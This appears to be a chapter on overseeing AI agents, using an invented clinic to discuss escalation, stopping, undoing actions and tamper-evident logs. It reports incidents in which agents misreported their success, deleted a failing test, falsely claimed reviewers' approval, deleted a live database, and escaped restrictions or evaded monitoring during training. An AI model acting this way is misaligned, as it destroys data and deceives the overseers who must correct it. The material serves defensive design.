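This assumes that one question can settle the whole batch, which is true when all the messages depend on the same fact. The receptionist can answer "Is the clinic closed tomorrow?" as quickly for 40 patients as for one. If the 40 cancellations had unrelated reasons, the receptionist would have to check each one, at a cost of €60, and the rule would favour sending them. The scaffold should therefore group actions by cause and ask once about each cause.

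The rule also uses average losses. If the messages all depend on one fact, the €24 is the average of a 98% chance of losing nothing and a 2% chance of losing €1,200. A clinic that wants to avoid rare, large losses should ask more often than the rule requires. An *L* of €30 is far too low for a patient who might miss chemotherapy, so the clinic needs different values of *L* for different appointments.

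### Why an agent's own estimate of error is weak

The software firm could get the 2% from records of how many cancellations turned out to be wrong in an ordinary month, but that figure would be far too low on an evening when the calendar is empty. If faults empty the calendar 12 times a year, and the clinic really cancels a full day once every two years, there will be 24 false empty lists and one true one over two years. The chance that an empty list is false is then 24/25, or 96%, and even a single cancellation has an expected loss of €28.80.

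A model could do this calculation, but it may read the evidence in a way that favours finishing the task. When Anthropic investigated one of its security incidents, it showed pieces of the evidence to separate copies of the model without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real than the model had been during the task. Similarly, a model instructed to announce cancellations at the clinic might treat an empty calendar as 40 cancellations. Anthropic found that additional alignment training reduced this bias on a separate test, but the model's estimates may still be inaccurate.

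Agents' reports on their own work can also be wrong. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with programming agents and found that the agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. One agent reported that it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one that it failed to convert. These false reports are likely to come from runs where something went wrong, which is when a person most needs an accurate report.

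It is safer to have the scaffold decide when to ask, using past records and fixed limits such as the number of messages. The model's uncertainty can be an additional reason to ask, but its confidence shouldn't override a limit. The estimate of *p* doesn't need to be precise when a lot is at stake. For the batch of 40, asking is worthwhile whenever *p* exceeds €1.50/€1,200, or one in 800, and nobody at the clinic could honestly claim that an empty calendar is wrong less often than that.

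### Classifying exceptions and testing for them

*SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists 36 types of exception that can occur in an agent, drawn from 55 publications selected from an initial 1,761. It groups them by where they arise, using 12 parts of the agent or its surroundings, such as its goal, its memory, its tools or another agent. Eight types, including an ambiguous goal, occur only while the agent is reasoning or planning. For example, a music student who tells a tutoring agent "this is too slow" could mean the playback or the pace of the lessons. "Stopping too early" is also one of the 36 types, so an agent can't avoid exceptions by giving up whenever it is unsure.

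Zhou and colleagues argue that existing methods often treat the symptom and miss its cause in earlier reasoning. In the clinic, a check on the message tool might detect 40 cancellations and slow them down, but the mistaken conclusion about the calendar would remain in the prompt. These methods also often lack an orderly way to escalate when the first repair doesn't work.

SHIELDA, the researchers' own system, classifies the exception and selects a prepared response from a register. A response can combine a local repair, a decision about how to continue the task, and a return to an earlier state. The researchers tested SHIELDA on one programming agent, AutoPR, where it recovered from an exception that had begun in the agent's reasoning. This shows that the method can work, but one case is not enough to estimate how often it does.

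Designers can use the list to check what their agent would do in each case, but it doesn't show how common each type is. The review excluded failures unrelated to the agent's logic, such as hardware crashes and network trouble. The calendar's wrong setting might therefore not be on the list, although the bad output and the faulty reasoning that followed would be.

Designers can also cause faults on purpose and watch how the agent responds, which engineers call fault injection. The clinic's software firm could connect the agent to a copy of the calendar that sometimes times out, returns half the bookings or returns none, and count how often the agent tries to write to patients. Anthropic's simulation of the most serious security incident similarly used a task with no permitted solution. Before the incidents, the company had never tested an impossible task combined with mixed signs of what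 was real, but it has since added this to its checks before release.

The percentages from such tests may not match how models behave in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. The models' assumptions about the test's purpose seem to be part of the reason. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose changed its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose changed the rate in the opposite direction.

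A test can also understate the risk, as Anthropic's earlier checks on Mythos 5 did. So the clinic shouldn't use a failure rate from fault injection as its value of *p*. Fault injection is much better for finding out which faults lead to harm. If the agent writes to patients even once after receiving an empty list, the firm has found something to fix, whatever the true failure rate is.

### Training a model to accept an obstacle

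Developers usually train agents partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and receives a reward for success. If a task is impossible, a model that reports this may get nothing, while a model that cheats gets the reward. If this happens often enough, the model learns to look for a way around every obstacle.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that training tasks which a model can cheat on, or can't solve without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misbehaviour. During a pause of about a month in spring 2026, the company flagged problems such as cheating and broken tasks in over 10% of the training environments it was using. It later deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments. In cybersecurity simulations, this model tried to break out of its restricted area and get around safety monitoring. It behaved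 worse in these simulations than it had before this training, and worse than several of Anthropic's public models.

This is decent evidence that bad tasks can teach a model to persist when it should stop, though Anthropic doesn't regard them as the only cause. The obvious remedy is to repair or remove such tasks. A developer could also keep some impossible tasks on purpose and reward the model for stopping and explaining why it can't go on. The developer would have to mix these with tasks that are difficult but possible, or the model might learn to give up too easily. The model would also have to learn which obstacles to respect. For example, an agent should correct a misspelt file name and try again, but it should stop if it is denied access.

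Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic is changing its training to make further misbehaviour less likely. According to Bot Mutiny, the company also admits that alignment training alone isn't enough yet.

Deployers can give a model better tasks, even though they can't retrain it. Anthropic advises organisations testing its models to first confirm that a task is solvable, because agents often look for other routes when a target is offline. The clinic could have its scaffold check that the calendar is working before the evening run starts.

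Anthropic also recommends phrasing limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access", because a claim can be false. In the security incidents, the company had wrongly told its models that they had no internet access, which may have led them to doubt that the systems they found were real. The clinic would make a similar mistake if it told its agent that "the calendar is always up to date", because the agent would then take an empty calendar to mean that there were no appointments. The instruction "If tomorrow's calendar is empty, do not contact patients" is good whether or not the calendar is working.

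Better-worded instructions have limits, though. According to a post on the developers' forum PyTorchKR (2026) that summarizes Anthropic's October report in Korean, the company thinks stating targets and permitted actions more clearly might have prevented some of the failures, but notes that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day.

### Will people just approve everything?

If agents escalated constantly, people would again start approving requests without reading them. Even specialists can dismiss warnings too readily, and a receptionist with a queue at the desk is unlikely to be more careful. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use for too long. At the time, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them.

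The rule for asking can take this into account. If a person catches only a share *q* of the mistakes, asking is worthwhile when

q × p × L > c.

If the receptionist catches 90% of mistakes when there are three requests a day but 30% when there are 60, the question about the 40 cancellations prevents an expected loss of €21.60 on a quiet day and €7.20 on a busy one. It is worth asking on both days, but the other requests make it much less valuable on the busy one. A needless question therefore does more harm than taking up €1.50 of the receptionist's time, because it also makes the next important question less likely to get a proper answer.

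This is a reason for the agent to ask for help rarely rather than never. It can resolve many exceptions on its own by retrying or using an approved substitute, and it can list less urgent ones for someone to review in the morning. If nobody answers an urgent question, the scaffold should leave the messages unsent, since silence isn't approval.

The agent's question should also give the evidence behind its conclusion. "Approve 40 cancellation notices?" treats the conclusion as a fact and encourages the receptionist to say yes. A better question is "The calendar shows no bookings for tomorrow, but this morning it showed 40. Is the clinic closed?", which anyone who works there can answer in seconds. The answer should go directly to the scaffold, because some of the programming agents that Zhang studied falsely claimed to have approval from the agents assigned to review their work.

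The clinic can also test whether its receptionists are paying attention by occasionally inserting a harmless request that they ought to refuse, much as airports test screeners by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage. If the receptionists approve most of the test requests, the clinic should reduce how often the agent asks for their approval. If that would mean letting the agent take too many doubtful actions alone, the agent is not suited to the job the clinic has given it.

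## Stopping an agent and undoing what it did

When an agent goes wrong, somebody has to stop it and repair what it has done. Stopping it takes care, because an agent that stops halfway through a task can leave things worse than if it had finished.

### Safe states

A system is in a safe state when it can stay as it is without causing further harm until a person decides what to do next. Switching off a circular saw is enough to make it safe, but an aeroplane in flight has to land first.

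Suppose the invented clinic's agent is moving 6,000 bookings from an old calendar to a new one, and somebody stops it after 2,500. Receptionists who open the new calendar see free slots that patients have already booked in the old one, and they book those slots again. Every hour that the bookings stay split between the two calendars adds more double bookings, so stopping the agent does more harm than letting it finish.

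The software firm can avoid this by having the agent copy the bookings while the staff keep using the old calendar. A program then compares the two calendars, including any bookings added in the meantime, and the staff switch to the new one only if the calendars match. If the agent stops before the switch, nothing has changed for the clinic, and somebody can delete the partial copy.

*Statement 11*, part of an Australian government standard for AI in public agencies, tells agencies to design ways to intervene, such as automatic recovery to a safe state, transfer of control and manual override. For the clinic, this means that as well as switching off the agent, a stop button should make the scaffold let the current tool call finish, refuse any further call that changes something, and show the receptionist which calls it has carried out. That list should come from the scaffold because the model's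 own account may be wrong.

### Which actions can be undone

An action is reversible if a later action can restore the earlier state completely. Some actions can't be reversed, but a compensating action can offset at least part of the harm. Others are fully irreversible because no later action can make up for them.

| Action by the clinic's agent | Can the clinic undo it? | What the clinic can do |
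|---|---|---|
| Reserve a free slot | Yes | Release the slot |
| Cancel an appointment | Yes, until another patient takes the slot | Restore the appointment, or offer the nearest free one |
| Tell a patient that an appointment is off | No, but it can compensate | Send a correction and telephone anyone who doesn't reply |
| Reveal a diagnosis to a patient's employer | No | Apologise and report the breach |

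After the 40 false cancellations, the bookings came back without any work by the clinic. If the agent had deleted them, the clinic could have restored them from a backup, as long as nobody had given the slots away.

The clinic can only correct the messages. It can tell the same 40 patients that their appointments are going ahead, but some will not read this in time or will have made other plans. It can offer those patients another date, which makes up for some of the trouble but not for a week's delay in treatment. The agent shouldn't send the corrections on its own, because it would be relying on the same calendar that led to the first mistake, and a second false message would be harder to explain.

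### A deleted database

In April 2026 a programming agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that supplies software to car rental businesses. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) relays the account of its founder, Jer Crane. The agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate area for trying out changes. It ran into a problem with its credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company, Railway. The volume held the live data, and a single request deleted it in nine seconds, along with what Crane took to be all its recent backups.

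Railway gave its own account in Abdelwahab's blog post, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found a key on the user's computer that gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway also offers keys limited to one project or one environment, but its website didn't make clear which to choose, and the easiest route produced a key with more access than the work required. This was a failure of least privilege. If the key had been limited to the staging environment, the agent's mistake would probably have stayed there.

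Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume through its website, but a program's request to delete a volume took effect immediately. Another customer had lost a volume this way on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that the 48 hours applied only to deletions through the website and that the documentation for programmers warned that deletion was permanent.

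Crane had a complete backup, but it was three months old. PocketOS spent hours helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, puts the outage at 30 hours. Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, and Abdelwahab says the deletion had only made the customer's own backups look unavailable. PocketOS was fortunate, because a customer can't plan around a backup it can't see or restore.

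Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs (Railway, *Changelog #0288*, 2026). It also delays the deletion of backups and is reviewing how customers choose their keys.

Before PocketOS lost its live database, an agent from the programming platform Replit had deleted another company's in July 2025, during a freeze on all changes, as Fortune (2025) reported. Some toolmakers have responded by adding checks. Prisma, which makes database software, refuses the most destructive commands from agents it detects until a person consents. This check would not have protected PocketOS's database, because the agent sent its request directly to the hosting company. An undo function or a consent check has to cover every route to an action, including old ones that the designers expect only programs to use.

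### Previews and delays

A preview shows a person what will change before the changes are made. Railway's website collects a customer's changes, displays the differences, and applies them only after the customer confirms. A preview of "40 cancellations, no bookings left tomorrow" would have made the clinic's problem obvious if somebody had been there to read it at six in the evening.

Delayed execution gives people longer to notice. Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, explains how the website's version works:

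1. The software marks the volume with a deletion time 48 hours away.
2. It emails the administrators.
3. It waits until somebody cancels the deletion or the time runs out.
4. If somebody cancels, it removes the mark and restores the volume.
5. Otherwise it deletes the volume permanently.

If an error occurs, the software removes the mark and reports the failure, which is a sensible default. But the code that Abdelwahab published deletes immediately when a request doesn't identify the user or the change it belongs to. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, it would wait when that information is missing.

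The clinic could use a similar delay for outgoing mail, with the scaffold holding each message for 30 minutes and checking the calendar again before sending it. The 40 cancellation messages from 18:00 would be due at 18:30. By then the bookings would be back in the calendar, and the scaffold would discard the messages. Without the second check, the patients would receive the same false messages half an hour later.

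The right delay depends on the message. A message about an appointment tomorrow afternoon can wait half an hour, but a cancellation notice can't if the patient is about to leave home.

### Transactions, checkpoints and sagas

A database transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If the clinic's agent cancels Thursday's appointment and books Tuesday's in one transaction, a crash between the two steps leaves Thursday's appointment in place. But the transaction covers only the database, so it can't include the confirmation email, which goes through another system.

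A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state that people can return to. Programming agents can use checkpoints freely when they work on their own copy of the files. A shared calendar is harder to roll back, because restoring the copy from five o'clock also removes every booking the receptionists have made since. Restoring the agent's memory without restoring the outside world is also dangerous, because an agent that returns to a point before it sent a message has no record of sending it and may send it again.

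The computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed another method, the saga, in 1987. They were concerned with database jobs that run for so long that a single transaction would keep other users waiting. A saga splits the job into smaller transactions and pairs each with a compensating action. If a job has completed steps T1 to Tj when it fails, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order:

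T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1.

Moving Maria Santos's appointment could work like this:

| Step | Compensating action |
|---|---|
| T1: book Tuesday | C1: release Tuesday |
| T2: cancel Thursday | C2: book Thursday again |
| T3: send the confirmation | C3: send a correction |

If the agent can't cancel Thursday's appointment because the calendar rejects the request, the scaffold runs C1, and Maria Santos keeps her original appointment. If the mail system fails at T3, the scaffold would do better to retry the message or ask a receptionist to ring her than to run C2 and then C1, because the move itself was correct.

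The order of the steps matters as much as the compensating actions. The agent books Tuesday before cancelling Thursday, so the patient always has at least one appointment and the agent can stop safely at any point. It sends the message last because that is the hardest step to undo.

Unlike a single transaction, a saga lets other people see and use its intermediate results. Another patient can take Thursday's slot between T2 and C2, and then C2 can't restore the appointment. The scaffold could reduce this risk by holding the slot for a few minutes after the cancellation. Compensating actions can also fail, so the scaffold needs to retry them and tell a person if they keep failing.

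### Agent software with an undo function

An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so a programmer can't write the whole saga in advance but can write a compensating action for each tool.

*GoEX* (2024) proposes a system for running agents in which people check the effects of an action afterwards and reverse it if necessary. It argues that people often find it easier to judge a result than to judge code before it runs. Where an action can't be reversed, the system tries to limit the damage by restricting what the agent can reach. *GoEX* presents this as a vision with open research questions. Its main limitation is that checking afterwards is too late for some actions, such as sending the clinic's messages.

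*SagaLLM* (2025) applies sagas to plans that several agents carry out together. It saves each step's inputs, outputs and context so that it can compensate for the step much later or when the original agent is no longer available. If one operation fails, it compensates for that operation. If the whole plan fails, it uses a record of the dependencies between steps to run the compensating actions in a suitable order.

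*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises *SagaLLM* for leaving part of this work to a language model, such as finding the inputs for a compensating tool call. Repeated attempts make the prompt longer and more complicated, which makes a mistake more likely. The clinic's agent might search its prompt for the booking to restore and pick one for the other Maria Santos. *RAC* uses a log of the agent's actions instead. This seems better where it's possible, because the scaffold has the exact booking number when it makes the change and can save the matching compensating call then.

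*Agent libOS* (2026) reviews earlier systems of this kind and concludes that a log or a local transaction can't by itself guarantee that outside effects will be undone. Each kind of effect needs its own mechanism. The paper's own system records how far an action can be rolled back, but treats any compensating action as a new operation that needs separate permission. This makes undoing slower, but prevents an agent from using "undo" to get around its limits. At the clinic, for instance, an agent that is allowed to release slots but not book them shouldn't be able to make a booking by undoing a cancellation.

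Most agents in use have not caught up with these methods. According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), the software that runs today's agents falls furthest short of the paper's design on rollback. The design attaches a compensating instruction to every action that affects the outside world, but it does not fully solve rollback for agents that work at the same time. If one agent cancels an appointment and another gives the slot to somebody else, undoing the first agent's work also means changing the second's.

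### The stop has to work

In one test at Anthropic, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to abort, but the command failed because the testing software was misconfigured. The model tried to give up seven more times and in the meantime broke into an outside party's computer.

Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that on 20 September 2026 OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes after an agent in training first reached an outside chatbot. The run was expected to stop automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

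In that time, an agent that sends one email every ten seconds would send 900, so a deployer can't rely on alerts alone. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a page of documentation for customers, warns that setting up alerts doesn't turn on automatic stopping. Depending on how a customer's software connects to OpenAI's models, the monitoring may be able to block a conversation, only send alerts about it, or not cover it at all. A customer who has seen the alerts work might reasonably but wrongly assume that automatic stopping works too.

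The only way to find out how well the stop button works is to test it. The clinic's software firm could run the agent on a copy of the calendar, press the button and measure how long the agent keeps making changes. It should do this while a batch of messages is half sent, while a sub-agent is still working and while delayed messages are waiting in the queue. The firm also needs a way to stop the agent if the scaffold has crashed, such as cancelling the agent's keys to the calendar and mail systems. It should repeat the test after every major update, since a change elsewhere in the software can break a stop that used to work.

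Governments and developers have started to require such checks. Stan reports that California's governor signed an order on 18 September telling officials to advance a "kill switch" for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it works. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that, after its own failure, OpenAI paused training until it had tested the system further and confirmed that it had closed the gap in its network restrictions.

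### More freedom in stages

A deployer can also limit the damage from an agent's early mistakes by giving it freedom gradually. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes how Utah is trying this with an AI system from the company Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

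Even a perfect first stage provides limited evidence. If the system made a serious mistake with 3% of patients, the chance of seeing none among the first 100 would be

0.97^100 ≈ 0.05, or about 5%.

So after 100 patients without a mistake, an error rate above 3% is unlikely, but a rate of 1% is still possible. After 500 patients without a mistake, a rate above about 0.6% is unlikely. Both figures hold only if the physician recognises every mistake and later patients resemble the earlier ones.

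Moving from advance approval to later review is safe only if people can still correct most mistakes. This is reasonable for acne, because the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and a physician who finds a poor choice the next day can usually change it before it does much harm. The clinic could similarly let its agent change bookings and review the changes every evening. It should keep approving unusual messages in advance for much longer, because a receptionist who discovers in the evening that a message disclosed a diagnosis can't undo the disclosure.

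An earlier Utah pilot, with the company Doctronic, lets AI renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which reviewers check a random sample of about 10% of later renewals. Counting each class separately is a good idea because a system that handles blood pressure tablets well may still make mistakes with insulin. The clinic could also count each kind of task separately, and restart the count when its supplier replaces the underlying model.

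Random samples are much better at finding repeated mistakes than rare ones. A 10% sample has only a one in ten chance of including any particular mistake, but if the system makes the same mistake 20 times, the chance that at least one appears in the sample is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88, or 88%.

Utah's Medical Licensing Board was not satisfied with the staged approach. In April 2026, about three months after the Doctronic pilot began, the board strongly recommended suspending it, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026). The state nevertheless added three more pilots in October, including the one for acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

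## Decision logs: what to record and what a record can prove

Reviewers can check what an agent did only if somebody recorded it. Suppose the fictional clinic's log had only one line for the evening when the agent sent 40 false cancellations: "18:00, 40 messages sent". Reviewers couldn't tell whether the agent had obeyed a hostile email, misread the calendar or carried out a receptionist's request.

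### Logs, traces and explanations

People often use the following terms interchangeably, but they mean different things.

| Term | Meaning | In the invented clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Dated entries that software writes as it runs | The mail system's list of sent messages |
| Trace | The ordered record of one agent run, including inputs, tool calls and results | Everything from the start of the evening check to its last message |
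| Provenance | Where a piece of data came from and what has happened to it since | The empty list came from the calendar at 18:00 |
| Traceability | The ability to reconstruct from records what led to an outcome | Somebody can work back from a patient's false message to the empty list |
| Auditability | The ability of an authorised reviewer to check decisions, actions and claims against records | An inspector can check whether a person really approves unusual messages |
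| Explanation | An account of why something happened | Why the model took an empty list to mean 40 cancellations |

Jenkins and colleagues say traceability has to cover the people involved, the data, the model versions and the approvals. Several companies may hold this information, so a good log at the clinic isn't enough.

Even a complete trace can show what happened without showing why. The clinic's trace could prove that the model received an empty list and then requested 40 messages. The reason lies in the model's internal calculations, which the trace doesn't contain.

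### What to record

A useful unit is the step, meaning one pass through the model and the tool calls that follow from it. In the first step of the evening check, the model requested tomorrow's bookings and the calendar returned none. The record of the second step, in which the model misread the empty list, could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run and step | Evening check of 3 March, step 2 |
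| Time | 18:00:09 |
| Model and prompt | Exact version of the model; clinic's instructions, version 12 |
| Input sources | Calendar's reply in step 1: no bookings for 4 March, database "test" |
| Memory read | List saved at 08:00: 40 bookings for 4 March |
| Tool calls and parameters | "Send message" 40 times, with the cancellation template and 40 patient numbers |
| Result | Mail system accepted all 40 |
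| Memory written | "All bookings for 4 March cancelled" |
| Permission used | Evening check: may write to addresses on file |
| Human approval | None required, none given |
| Delegation | Started by the clinic's timer; no sub-agents |
| Written reasoning | "The calendar shows no bookings for tomorrow, so all 40 have been cancelled." |

An investigator can rule out several causes within minutes. The inputs include no email, so the agent was not following an instruction planted in the mailbox that evening. The agent wrote only to permitted addresses, and no receptionist approved the messages by mistake.

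The database name is the most useful entry and probably the easiest to leave out. Without it, the record would look the same as on a day when the clinic really was closed. The software firm must arrange beforehand for the calendar to include the name in its replies. The memory entry also matters, because the false note remains after the calendar recovers, and the next morning's run might read it.

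Pustozerova and colleagues drew up a list of 17 elements to record, with advice from 23 experts. The list separates what the design allows, such as the tools available to the agent, from what the agent did, such as the tools it used. This distinction is useful at the clinic, where the trace shows that nobody approved the messages and the settings show that approval wasn't required. If an agent can change its own memory, the researchers recommend saving the full contents because a version number won't be enough. They also recommend saving the whole prompt, because manipulated text may exist only while the agent is running.

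The list includes the authentication tokens an agent uses, but anyone who reads a log containing working tokens can use them. Recording a token's serial number instead is safer and still shows which permission the agent used.

Entries should also make sense to a person. An agent that works by clicking on a screen may produce the entry "click at 412, 300", which is useless unless the log also records that this was the "Approve" button. Systems' clocks may also differ. If the calendar's clock runs a minute ahead of the mail system's, investigators can still match the entries by a shared run number.

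Policies change too. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) recommends logging the version of each policy, so that reviewers can later examine the policy as well as the agent's behaviour. If the clinic raised its limit on messages from 10 to 50 in February, an investigator needs to know that the agent was working under the new limit in March.

### Proving that a person approved

In *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) say that agents' records should include human approvals, overrides and corrections. The paper includes an email agent's activity log, which shows when the agent requested approval, through which channel, and why it needed approval at that point.

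A record of an approval may prove very little. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes an invented firm that says "a person approves every external email" from its agent. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, which shows only that somebody using a certain account clicked a button in the agent's own software. The firm's policy requires a permission for that exact recipient and attachment, and the separate server that issues permissions has no record of one. If the server's log is complete, this email disproves the firm's claim.

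The clinic's approvals should therefore come from a system the agent can't write to, and each should identify the recipient and the message text. One approval can cover a batch of messages if it lists them all. No log can show whether the receptionist understood what they were approving.

Zhao argues that a claim about an agent is auditable only if somebody specifies four things in advance: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" fails this test. "In March, the clinic's receptionist approved every message outside the standard templates before it was sent" could pass, once the clinic has named the policy, the records and the rule.

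Records can support a claim, contradict it or leave it undecidable. If a clinic has lost its approval records for one afternoon, the remaining records can't show whether the receptionist approved that afternoon's messages. Losing the records is a fault in itself, but it doesn't prove that the agent acted without permission.

### Tamper-evident logs

Anyone with write access to an ordinary log can change it unnoticed. A hash chain makes such changes detectable by using a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 characters whatever the length of the text. Changing one letter of the text gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

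Each fingerprint in the chain also covers the one before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ r_i).

Here r_i is the i-th record, ‖ joins two pieces of text end to end, and h_0 is a fixed starting value.

Suppose record 2 shows that the agent sent 40 messages, and somebody changes the number to four. A program that recalculates the chain gets a different h_2 from the one in the log. If they replace h_2 as well, h_3 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an agent permission system whose log also numbers each row. Its checking program can report whether the first break is a missing number, a wrong link to the previous row or altered content.

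The chain doesn't stop somebody who can rewrite the whole log. The hash function is public, so they can change record 2, recalculate every later fingerprint and produce a chain that passes the check. Cutting off the end is even easier. If somebody deletes the last 41 of 500 records, the remaining 459 still form a valid chain.

To detect this, the clinic needs an outside anchor, which is a copy of the latest fingerprint held by someone who doesn't control the log. If an outsider holds h_500, a log with only 459 records can't reproduce it, and a rewritten log gives a different value. But an anchor protects only the records that came before it. If the scaffold sends out a fingerprint every hour on the hour, then until 19:00 somebody could delete the record of the 40 messages at 18:30 without breaking any anchored part of the chain. Sending a fingerprint after each batch of messages would shorten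 this gap to seconds and add little traffic, since each fingerprint is only 64 characters.

The anchor doesn't have to be on a blockchain, although *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) and several similar proposals use one. The paper acknowledges that trusted timestamps or public append-only logs may provide similar properties. It also notes that if an organisation runs the append-only log itself, outsiders still have to trust that organisation. If the software firm kept the agent, the log and the anchor, the clinic would depend on the firm's honesty. To avoid this, the scaffold could email each fingerprint to the clinic's accountant.

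### False and missing entries

A hash chain protects a record only after the software has written it, so it can't detect a record that was false from the start or an event nobody recorded. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in a log that an agent's scaffold kept about itself. A hash chain on the log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the scaffold flagged all 28. The sample is small, but the chain's failure follows from how it works.

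Zhao also proves the point about omissions formally. Suppose the clinic's log lists 40 messages. The agent may have sent exactly those 40, or it may have sent a 41st without recording it. The log is identical in both cases, so examining the log alone can't show which happened, even if it has signatures and an outside anchor. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a tamper-evident recorder for agents and states that the recorder does not aim to provide completeness.

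The remedy is a second record that neither the agent nor its scaffold writes. The clinic's mail system already keeps its own list of messages, and a program could compare that list with the agent's log every evening. The comparison would show which messages are missing from the log and which log entries describe messages that never went out or never existed.

This comparison works only if the agent has its own mail account. In Zhao's example, the mail system shows four emails from the agent's account and the agent's log shows three. If a person can also send from that account, the auditor can't tell who sent the fourth. The mail system's list also omits messages sent by another route. Restricting the agent to one way of sending messages therefore makes its records more reliable and leaks less likely.

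Disproving a claim is easier than supporting it. One unapproved message disproves the clinic's claim about approvals, but supporting that claim requires records that would have revealed any unapproved message.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logs for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, such a system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use.

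Article 19 requires providers, the companies that supply these systems, to keep the logs for at least six months, according to the text published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for logs under deployers' control, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Other laws, especially on data protection, may set a different period.

Article 12 lists specific fields only for certain biometric systems, whose logs must include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results. Pustozerova and colleagues note that none of the three articles prescribes fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. They also warn that six months may be too short if an attacker compromises an agent gradually. An instruction that an attacker planted in the agent's memory in January might take effect in August, after the clinic had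 deleted the record of its source. Technical standards may fill some of these gaps. According to Zhao, an international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft by September 2026, and a European one was awaiting approval.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Most systems on the market by the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The clinic's booking agent is probably not high-risk, though an agent that decided which patients needed emergency care might be.

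The 2026 Singapore Consensus is not binding. Its more specific companion report on agents includes an auditability principle, under which authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during a run and afterwards. Developers should build logs that capture inputs, tool calls, parameters, results and reasoning, including plans that the agent rejected. Deployers should protect the logs from tampering and use them to raise alerts. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep their records consistent.

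### More detail exposes more people

A log detailed enough to satisfy every investigator would seriously threaten privacy. Full traces of the clinic's agent would include every email and patient record the model received. At 200 runs a day, six months of traces would cover about 36,000 runs, and a thief could copy them all from one place. Jenkins and colleagues call this the traceability paradox, and say technology alone can't resolve it because somebody has to judge how to balance accountability against privacy.

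Data that never reaches the agent can't end up in its log. How much of the rest to record depends on what investigators may need to find out. To explain the 40 cancellations, they need times, counts and the name of the database, but not patients' names. If the agent confuses the two patients called Maria Santos, they need to know that the search found two people and which one the agent chose. If an attacker sends a hostile email, investigators need its exact wording.

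| Method | How it protects people | What it costs an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Software removes personal details before saving the record | Nobody can recover the details, even if they turn out to matter |
| Keyed references | The log contains codes, and the details stay in another system | The investigator needs access to that system, where the details may have changed |
| Tiered access | Most reviewers see an outline, and only a few can open the rest | Getting permission takes time, and some reviewers may miss a pattern |
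| Retention limits | The clinic deletes records after a fixed time | Evidence may disappear before anyone notices the problem |

Redaction could ruin the Maria Santos investigation. If the software replaced both names with "[patient]", nobody could tell that the names were the same. It might also remove the outside address from a hostile email, which is the best clue to where the attacker wanted the data to go. Redaction is best for details that no plausible investigation would need.

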